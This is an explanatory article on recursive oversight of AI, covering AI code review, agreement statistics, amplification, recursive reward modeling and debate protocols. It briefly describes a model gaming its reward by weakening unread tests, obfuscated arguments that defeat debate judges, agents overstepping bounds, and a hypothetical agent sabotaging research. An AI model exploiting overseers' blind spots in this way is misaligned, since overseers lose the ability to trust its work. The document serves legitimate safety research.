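# Recursive oversight of AI, and why overseers agree less on complex tasks

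## What recursive oversight is and how agreement is measured

Recursive oversight is the supervision of AI by overseers who are themselves supervised, or who rely on AI that earlier supervision helped to train. An overseer can be a person or a model, and can check either an output or another overseer's verdict. AI safety researchers study recursive oversight because AI systems now produce more work than people can read, and some of that work is too hard for the people who would have to judge it. Overseers often disagree, and they tend to disagree more as the work gets more complex.

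Code review is an everyday example. When a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to a shared body of code (a "pull request"), someone else normally reads it before it goes in. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a tool that has a team of AI agents read the change first. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the agents search for bugs in parallel, check the reported bugs to remove false alarms, rank the rest by severity and post a comment. The tool cannot approve the change, so a person then makes that decision. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Since Anthropic began using the tool on its own code, the share of pull requests that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%.

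In recursive oversight, overseers at several levels of a hierarchy review a long AI-written program. Level 1 overseers search the program for bugs, level 2 overseers check the level 1 findings, and a person at level 3 approves or rejects the change.

### Why people cannot check everything directly

Limited capacity for human review is the most visible obstacle. Anthropic built its tool after code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and reviewers were only skimming many pull requests. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution, but it fits what the AI companies report about themselves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension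 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human review long before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand.

Expertise also has limits. Many current models are trained on human ratings, which push them toward the outputs people liked. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) argues that this becomes untenable once raters can no longer follow the outputs. Judging answers gets difficult even before that point. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* points out that on hard enough problems, experts disagree about the solution even when they agree that a correct one exists.

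A trained model can also learn its overseers' mistakes. Anthropic compares the model to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and learns to give answers that earn high marks, even when the student knows they are flawed. R denotes the reward signal used in training, such as human approval, and R* denotes the true reward, which nobody can observe directly. Random errors in R tend to average out over many ratings, but systematic errors do not. For example, if reviewers never open the test files, a model can earn approval by weakening the tests. A model that can predict the difference R − R* can therefore raise its score without doing better work, and more ratings of the same kind will not correct this.

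### From R to R′

Scalable oversight is the general name for attempts to keep supervision reliable as AI becomes more capable than its supervisors. The meaning has changed somewhat over time. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues, whose definition Bodkin and colleagues cite, were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) instead emphasized ability, describing the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

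Recursive oversight is one approach to that problem. Anthropic formulated it in 2025 as a procedure that starts from an imperfect reward signal R and uses it to build a better one, R′. With human ratings as the starting point, one version goes like this:

1. People rate a model's outputs. Their ratings are R.
2. Developers train an AI assistant on R.
3. People rate outputs again, now with the assistant pointing out possible flaws or splitting the task into parts they can manage. The assisted ratings are R′.
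4. Developers train a better assistant on R′, use it to produce R″, and so on.

The procedure helps only if R′ is closer to R* than R was, and the steps don't guarantee this. An assistant trained on R may have learned R's blind spots and may steer the rater away from the flaws that matter. Anthropic therefore suggests experiments in which R* is known. Researchers take a correct signal, add systematic errors to get R, make sure the model understands those errors, train the model on R with or without an oversight technique, and score the result against R*. Another family of methods, weak-to-strong generalization, does not try to improve R. Researchers train a strong model on the flawed signal and hope it will generalize to the task its overseers had in mind.

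In a plainer sense, "recursive oversight" also means supervisors checking other supervisors. Both AI and human overseers may need such checks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that AI agents set to monitor other agents are exposed to the same risks as the agents they monitor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that the mere presence of human overseers can create an illusion of control, and calls for methods to evaluate whether oversight works. Bodkin and colleagues propose a hierarchy of supervisors for AI laboratories. Auditors would question researchers, without AI assistance, about the AI-written work those researchers had accepted, and a review board would oversee the auditors and hear appeals. This proposal does not require training a model on the verdicts, while the R to R′ procedure can run with a single human overseer whose assistant improves from round to round. A workable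 definition therefore has to include both oversight in which overseers are themselves overseen and oversight that is used to build better oversight.

Researchers disagree about whether debate counts as recursive oversight. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, often a weaker model or a person. Anthropic lists debate as recursive oversight, along with task decomposition (breaking a hard task into parts that people can supervise) and prover-verifier games, in which one model produces solutions and another checks them. Some alignment researchers would reserve the term for techniques that build stronger oversight from weaker oversight, which includes task decomposition but not debate. Others define it more broadly as oversight with help from AI that is weaker than the system being overseen or about as strong, which includes debate.

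How developers use a debate's verdict matters more than what the method is called. A single debate may improve a single verdict, but it becomes a step from R to R′ when developers use the judge's verdicts to train the next generation of models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) simply classifies debate as scalable oversight, and adds that it might not scale to superhuman systems.

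### Levels, ground truth and complexity

Agreement between levels is how often an overseer's verdict matches that of the level below or above on the same case. Agreement within a level is how often overseers in the same position reach the same verdict on the same case, for example when two agents separately search one program for bugs. Agreement can be high within a level but low between levels, as when five agents from the same model return identical reports that the person above them rejects.

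Neither measures correctness, which requires ground truth, the correct verdict known independently of the overseers. Ground truth is scarce in real work. Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its review tool's findings as incorrect, but this figure measures agreement between levels. It leaves out every bug that no agent reported, and an engineer who trusts the tool may not mark a wrong finding as incorrect.

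OpenAI ran into a similar limit with the AI reviewer that reads every pull request inside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested how many known bugs the reviewer could find with a given amount of compute. Their test set held only problems that people had already identified, so it could not be used to check whether any new problems the reviewer reported were real.

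Task complexity, in this context, means whatever makes a task hard to check. It has at least four components, which need not rise together.

Length is the easiest measure of complexity to count. Anthropic's agents found problems in 84% of code changes of over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. They found fewer issues per line in the long changes, less than 0.75 per hundred lines compared with more than 1 in the short ones. Long changes may contain fewer bugs per line, or the agents may miss more of them, but we can't tell which without knowing how many bugs the changes actually contain.

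An overseer also has to trace what a step does to everything that relies on it. Anthropic describes a one-line code change that looked routine but would have broken the login mechanism of a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. The need to trace such effects is why Trębacz and colleagues got better reviews from a model that could open the whole repository and run code than from one that saw only the changed lines. The model with more access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

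Only overseers with enough expertise can check the work, and extra reading time is a poor substitute for that expertise. Vague criteria are a separate problem. OpenAI's reviewer works from incomplete specifications and shifting conventions and must often guess what the developer wanted. Two competent overseers can guess differently, and if the criteria are vague enough, there may be no single correct verdict.

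### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two overseers give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two overseers who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o stands for raw agreement, and p_e for the share of cases on which the two overseers would match by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

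Suppose overseers at levels 1 and 2 each judge the same 100 programs "fine" or "faulty". The table gives two invented sets of results.

| | Half the verdicts are "faulty" | Nearly all verdicts are "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Both levels: fine | 45 | 90 |
| Both levels: faulty | 45 | 0 |
| Level 1 faulty, level 2 fine | 5 | 5 |
| Level 1 fine, level 2 faulty | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
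| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the balanced set, each overseer flags 50 programs. By chance, both would flag a program 25% of the time and both would pass it 25% of the time, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each overseer flags only 5 programs, and they never flag the same one. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly above the observed 0.90, so kappa is slightly negative. Raw agreement would rise to 95% if level 2 approved all 100 programs without reading them.

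Oversight data often resemble the lopsided set because serious violations are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judge models, language models that score or compare outputs, with human annotators on whether coding agents had overstepped their bounds. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 on whether an agent had read files it should not have. On damage to the computing environment, which was very rare in some tasks, its kappa was −0.01 despite high raw agreement. In another field, commercial recommendation, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stages at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems failed in 7,763 cases. Raw agreement was 95.1%, chance agreement 93.0% and kappa 0.29.

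A low kappa on rare events is hard to interpret because a few cases determine its value. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected measures. A chance-corrected score also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives several definitions, including one in which each observer tosses a fair coin. Under that definition, both columns of the table would score 0.80. Many studies also label ranges of kappa values, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement between doctors, uses these labels but describes the ranges as arbitrary.

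Comparisons between raw agreement and kappa can mislead too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best judge had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. Correcting for chance probably explains only part of this gap, because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77.

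### Agreement and accuracy

Even a well-measured kappa says how far overseers match each other, and they can match while being wrong. If accuracy means how often the final verdict is correct, four combinations are possible:

- High agreement and high accuracy: both levels spot the faulty programs.
- High agreement and low accuracy: both levels miss the same faults, or level 2 approves whatever level 1 sends up.
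- Low agreement and high accuracy: level 1 makes many mistakes and level 2 corrects them.
- Low agreement and low accuracy: the levels contradict each other and the last word is often wrong.

Disagreement between overseers is more informative than agreement. When a case has two possible verdicts and only one is correct, exactly one of two overseers who disagree is wrong. If they agree on 60 programs out of 100, they have made at least 40 errors between them, although nobody yet knows who made each one. If they agree on all 100, their accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

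Norman and colleagues found that a single judge can also agree with itself while repeating the same mistake. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no preference for position would pick the first answer half the time. The model Qwen 3 8B favored one position about 69% of the time, yet its agreement with itself on repeated runs was above 0.95.

Layers of review may have the same problem when the overseers are closely related. At OpenAI, the same underlying model generates code and reviews it, and in the survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. If the model misses a fault when writing code, it may well miss it again in review, and the generator and reviewer would then agree despite the fault.

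## How layers of overseers are arranged

When overseers are arranged in levels, the person at the top doesn't have to read everything but does have to trust something they haven't read. The main proposals differ in what the lower levels pass upward. In a tree, they pass up answers to parts of a question or summaries of parts of a text. In a debate, two AI systems pass up a single disputed point. In other arrangements, the lower levels pass up critiques, or only the cases they could not settle.

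### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a method for training a model on questions too hard for any one person to answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed giving a human expert, H, several copies of the current model, X, as assistants. Suppose the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better:

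1. H splits the question into subquestions, such as what each design would cost and which residents it would serve badly.
2. Copies of X answer the subquestions.
3. H reads these answers, weighs them and answers the original question.
4. The developers train X to give H's final answer directly. H then starts again with the improved X.

At first X's answers are useless, so H can answer only the questions a person could answer alone. X learns those answers, H uses X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

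The only standard for a good answer is H's judgement, which enters when H chooses the subquestions and when H combines the answers. H may never see all the material. If the question concerns a hundred-page design document, H might read a few passages and rely on X for the rest. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and used it to produce the training data for X.

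In their experiments, a hand-coded algorithm rather than a person played the part of H on five toy problems. In one of them, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the question is where a given item ends up after, say, 32 shuffles. The algorithm asks X where the item is after 16 shuffles, then asks where an item in that position would be after 16 more. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Training X took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-coded algorithm per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether people can split real problems in the same way.

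During training, accuracy was lower on questions that needed more levels of splitting. A combined answer was slightly less accurate than the answers from X that H combined, because several of those had to be right at once. X's own answers to the same questions were less accurate still, because X learned by imitating the combined answers.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant with an additional check. The human and the model together produce the answers that the model imitates, and they also inspect the model from time to time during training.

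### Recursive reward modeling

In recursive reward modeling, people evaluate results instead of putting answers together. In ordinary reward modeling, a user gives feedback on what an agent does, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns to do whatever the reward model scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed repeating this process, with each trained agent helping the user evaluate the next. The user trains the first agent, A₁, unaided. A₁ then helps the user evaluate A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. This is an early version of the procedure that goes from R to R′.

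Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user rates the novel using these reports. The user can train the assistants in the same way, because a plot summary is easier to judge than a novel. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to them, up to the chief executive.

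The method relies on evaluation being easier than doing the task. Leike and colleagues note that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may take as much knowledge as giving it. Asking for an explanation helps, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

The evaluation also has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether the plot makes sense, the agent may learn to write plots that don't. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list the aspects to evaluate and another look for any it missed.

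With each round, the user leaves more of the details of the evaluation to assistants. Leike and colleagues did not know whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether training could dampen them. If the errors stay bounded, one could argue by induction that every agent in the hierarchy is sound, because the first agent is sound and each sound agent helps to produce another.

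### Summarizing a book in layers

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested a tree of this kind on whole novels. They used versions of GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, and the books averaged more than 100,000 words. A simple program therefore cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized the summaries until one was left.

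| Height in the tree | What the model summarizes | Summaries per book |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens from the book | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from height 0, up to 128 tokens each | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1, up to 192 tokens each | A few |
| 3 (usually the top) | The summaries from height 2, up to 384 tokens each | 1 |

The model also saw as many earlier summaries from the same layer as would fit, so that it could follow the story.

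Human labelers supervised individual summaries at every level of the tree. They either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or chose the better of two that the model had written. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the summarizer further. They began with passages from the start of each book and moved up the tree once the summaries of those passages looked reasonable.

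The labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. At height 2, they compared it with the summaries from height 1 and did not read the book. This saved a lot of time, because reading a whole book took a labeler over 12 hours and summarizing it took another hour, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree.

The narrow view also led to errors that labelers could miss. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeler one level up would have read about a proposal and had no reason to doubt it. Trees of this kind also lose themes that build through small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail is too minor to include in a summary.

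To test the whole-book summaries, Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full. On a scale from 1 to 7, more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and more than 15% scored a 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. They also scored well below individual tasks at any height, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from lower tasks to higher ones.

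The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summary was better. If they had two options and chose each equally often, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.6. They had all read the book, so the figure measures agreement among overseers at the same level under good conditions.

Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed less when they considered the input summaries less coherent, and the inputs got worse toward the top of the tree, but the researchers give no agreement figures for each level. Mistakes at lower levels can therefore cause disagreement among overseers higher up, even if those overseers are just as skilled. This noise in the labels may be one reason that training on the full tree worked no better than training on one small branch, though the researchers could not rule out other causes, including a bug.

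The researchers would have preferred to let labelers consult the original text when the inputs were confusing, but the models could process only short passages and labelers would have had more work. Models can now read an entire novel at once, so summarizing one no longer requires a tree of summaries, but a person still needs 12 hours to read it. Some of the same researchers later trained models to write critiques for human evaluators. Tools like Anthropic's code reviewer still use layers, with agents reporting their findings to a person who may not read all the code.

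### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems choose one branch for the judge to examine, whereas a tree passes something upward from every branch. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that both systems see a question, each give an answer, and then take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. Developers train both systems to win. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

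In a debate over where someone should go on vacation, Alice argues for Alaska and Bob argues for Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear most of what could be said about either place, but if both debaters always make their strongest available point, the outcome of this one exchange is evidence about all the exchanges they could have had.

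The same idea lets a judge check a claim that would take far too long to check in full. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are actually 168:

1. Alice splits her claim in two, for example 95 primes below 500 and 74 from 500 up. The judge checks that the numbers add up to 169.
2. Bob disputes the second number, which should be 73.
3. Alice splits the disputed range again, and Bob again says which half is wrong.
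4. After at most ten splits, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, so Alice cannot get rid of the error by splitting the range. Counting the primes below a billion would take only about 30 splits.

Complexity theory gives a sense of how far this could extend a judge's reach. Let q be the question, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the debaters' statements, and H the judge's verdict. Alice has a winning strategy if

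∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge sides with her. Suppose the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debate, this judge can check solutions to problems in the class NP. Irving and colleagues showed that a debate with polynomially many statements lets the same judge answer questions in PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

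They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. It identified 88.9% when an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that commitment, it identified 74.4%. Neither agent could fake a pixel, which made lying harder than it would be in a conversation. Researchers have since tested debate with people and language models as judges.

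### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob can tell which half of the claim is false. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find, even if both know it exists.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very large number N that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that N is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. One debater, Alice, nevertheless claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. The other debater, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. He has to pick a range to dispute, and he will probably pick one where Alice is right.

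Picking subclaims at random is a poor strategy for Bob in a deep debate. If Alice makes q subclaims per round for d rounds, and only one claim at the bottom is false, Bob reaches it with probability 1/q^d. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, that is one chance in a million.

The problem also arises outside cryptography. In 2020, human debaters arguing about physics problems built long arguments for wrong answers, and their opponents could not find the mistake. Honest arguments were often long too, and almost any step the judge checked in either kind would be correct, so the judge could not tell them apart. The two levels can therefore reach different conclusions even when no one at the lower level is mistaken, because both debaters know the answer is wrong while the judge has good reason to accept it.

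Amplification has the same weakness. The human, H, may split a question into subquestions that the model, X, cannot answer reliably, and its bad answers may look like good ones.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to give up the recursive splitting. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice has drafted a long contract, for example, the judge might read only a few sentences of it.

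"Doubly efficient" means that neither the honest debater nor the judge needs excessive computation. The honest debater can win with only polynomial effort, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. After training, no human takes part in individual debates, and users accept Alice's output unless Bob objects.

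The simplest version of the protocol assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. A second version allows people at the same level to disagree, and the debaters have to predict how much they will. Suppose one debater, Alice, is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. Alice estimates the chance that a person would agree the study is flawed, say 75%. If the other debater, Bob, objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree it is flawed is close enough to 75%.

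This version guarantees that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure. It also requires that small changes in human judgement have limited effects. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result must shift by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements grows with K² but doesn't depend on the argument's length. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 would require millions of judgements, though constants in proofs of this kind are often much larger than needed in practice.

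The main restriction is that Alice must be able to write down the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impossible, because a computation that is short for an AI may become far too long when broken into steps a person can judge. The protocol also treats human judgement as the standard of correctness, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case where people misjudge some of the steps as an open problem.

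### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol brings back recursive splitting but gives Bob an easier job. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
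3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply that the earlier estimate was off in the direction Alice named, Alice gains points. If it was off in the other direction, Alice loses points.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in an error late in the debate can make up for all earlier losses.

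In the example with N, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't reliably tell which estimates are too high or too low. She gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who suspects a bug but can't find it. The reviewer can withhold confidence until the programmer supplies enough tests.

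The protocol makes two guarantees. First, Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's winnings on average, using not much more computation than Alice, even if the argument is obfuscated. The computation required rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round must have few subclaims. Second, an honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable.

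An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. It is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρδ whenever each subclaim has at most a δ chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof in which all 100 steps must hold has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, Alice loses. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs instead.

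The required reliability also rises steeply with depth. In a debate with d levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees that Alice's answers at equilibrium are correct on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions if each of the two conditions on honest arguments holds with probability 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4, d = 5 and a target of 95% correct answers, each condition can fail on only about one question in 410,000. These conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary.

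The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each question, and it doesn't protect against systematic errors by the human judge. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability differently.

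*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents doubly-efficient protocols that use a single prover instead of two debaters, including protocols for computations that depend on human judgement.

Even a flawless protocol would not be enough to show that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that might sabotage the research it does inside an AI company. The argument that the agent is safe depends on four claims: training has made it good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and the company can tolerate occasional errors. The theorems mainly address the second claim.

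### Chains, ladders and tiers

Simpler arrangements place overseers in a single line. In a critique chain, the level 1 overseer assesses an answer, the level 2 overseer assesses that assessment, and so on. In a ladder, or nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one.

Tiers with escalation work like a clinic where a nurse handles routine cases and refers the rest to a doctor. A case moves up when a rule requires it, or when the lower overseers are unsure or disagree. This arrangement saves the most expert time, but it makes agreement harder to measure. The top tier sees mainly difficult cases, so it may often disagree with the tier below even if the two would agree on nearly everything else. If cases move up only when the lower overseers disagree, the top tier never sees the cases where they all make the same mistake.

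The table compares the information available to the top overseer in each arrangement. In a ladder, the top overseer is the person or trusted model that oversees the first rung.

| Arrangement | What the top overseer sees | What the top overseer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Answers to the subquestions | That those answers are correct |
| Recursive reward modeling | The result, with reports from assistants | That the reports are accurate and leave out nothing important |
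| Book summarization | Two candidate summaries and the summaries they draw on | That the lower summaries kept what mattered in the book |
| Original debate | One line of argument, ending in a point the judge can settle | That the debaters can find any flaw |
| Doubly-efficient debate | One disputed step of a full written argument | That Bob would have disputed any faulty step |
| Prover-estimator debate | One final subclaim and Bob's estimate of its probability | That training has made Bob's estimates good enough |
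| Critique chain | The last critique, sometimes with the earlier ones and the answer | That the critics raised the points that matter |
| Ladder of models | The behavior of the first, weakest model on the ladder | That each model can oversee the stronger one after it, and does so honestly |
| Tiers with escalation | The cases that lower tiers passed up | That the remaining cases were handled correctly |

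## Mathematical models of error and agreement across levels

In all of these arrangements, the top overseer relies on work done at lower levels. Simple probability shows how often that overseer should agree with the levels below, and how strongly their agreement suggests that they are right. The results depend on how often each overseer errs, whether overseers err on the same cases, how many steps the task has, and whether each level checks the work or only passes on a verdict. Economists have used similar models since the 1960s to study why large firms are hard to control.

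### Two overseers with independent errors

Suppose two overseers judge whether a program is fine or faulty, and each is right with probability a. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability a² and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)². There are only two possible verdicts, so two overseers who are both wrong also agree. The probability of agreement is therefore

a² + (1 − a)² = 1 − 2a(1 − a)

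If half the programs are faulty, and two overseers err independently and equally often on faulty and sound programs, their chance agreement is 50%. Cohen's kappa is then (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy of each overseer.

| Accuracy of each overseer | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Share of agreed verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 99.7% |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 94% |
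| 60% | 52% | 0.04 | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Falling accuracy is the simplest reason for agreement to fall on complex tasks. Kappa shows the fall more clearly than raw agreement does.

Agreement can drop below half when there are more than two possible verdicts. Suppose two overseers independently name the faulty line in a program, and each gets it right 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten wrong lines at random. They agree on 0.36 + 0.16/10 = 37.6% of programs.

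Overseers at different levels usually differ in skill. If their accuracies are a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A level 2 expert who is right 95% of the time agrees with a level 1 overseer who is right 60% of the time in only 59% of cases. Most of the disagreements are level 1 errors that the expert caught.

The formula is also symmetric around 50% accuracy. Two overseers who are each right only 5% of the time agree on 90.5% of cases, the same as two who are each right 95% of the time. Accuracy that low is unlikely across a whole job, but it can happen on a class of deceptive cases, such as programs that look clean but contain a well-hidden fault. As cases go from easy to hard to deceptive, agreement falls and then rises.

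Researchers can invert the formula to estimate accuracy from agreement. The labelers who read whole books for OpenAI's summarization project agreed nearly 80% of the time. If one summary in each pair was really better and the labelers' errors were independent, each labeler chose the better summary about 89% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and the estimate is unreliable if it doesn't hold.

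### Correlated errors

Let r be the correlation between two overseers' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the overseers always err together. Correlation adds r·a(1 − a) to the probability that both are right and the same amount to the probability that both are wrong. Agreement becomes

1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − r)

Two overseers who are each right 60% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.8, agree on 90.4% of cases. Two independent overseers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5%. Agreement rates alone would not distinguish the two pairs, even though the weaker pair is wrong in 39% of the cases where its members agree, compared with about 0.3% for the stronger pair.

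Agreement doesn't have to fall as tasks get harder. If accuracy drops from 95% to 60% while r rises from 0 to 0.8, agreement stays at about 90%. Something like this could happen if overseers who can no longer follow the work all rely on the same cues, such as a confident explanation or tidy formatting.

Overseers' errors can be correlated even if they share no blind spots. Suppose half the cases are so easy that every overseer gets them right, and on the other half each overseer is right 60% of the time, independently. Average accuracy is 80%, which would give 68% agreement if errors were independent across all cases. Actual agreement is 76%, the average of 100% on the easy cases and 52% on the hard ones, which corresponds to an error correlation of r = 0.25. A correlation measured over a mixed set of cases therefore reflects differences in difficulty as well as shared blind spots.

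### Tasks with many steps

Reviewers are less likely to agree fully on a longer task, even if no single step is harder. Suppose two reviewers check a program step by step. Each judges any given step correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on a given step with probability 1 − 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 98.02%. They agree on every step with probability 0.9802¹⁰ = 82% if the program has 10 steps, and 0.9802¹⁰⁰ = 14% if it has 100. The same multiplication applies to a chain of models, each overseeing the next, if a failure at one level is enough to lose control.

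Two of these 100-step reports rarely match completely. When they do, they are right about every step 99% of the time, because independent reviewers seldom make the same mistake in the same place.

A single overall verdict need not follow this formula, because many different reports lead to the same verdict. Suppose the program has no faults, and each reviewer calls it faulty if they flag even one step.

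| Steps in a flawless program | Step-by-step reports match in full | Each reviewer correctly says "fine" | Overall verdicts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 83% |
| 100 | 14% | 37% | 54% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 5% | 91% |

At 300 steps, both reviewers almost always flag something, so they agree that the program is faulty when it is not. They usually flag different things, but someone who compared only the overall verdicts would conclude that the reviewers do better on 300 steps than on 100.

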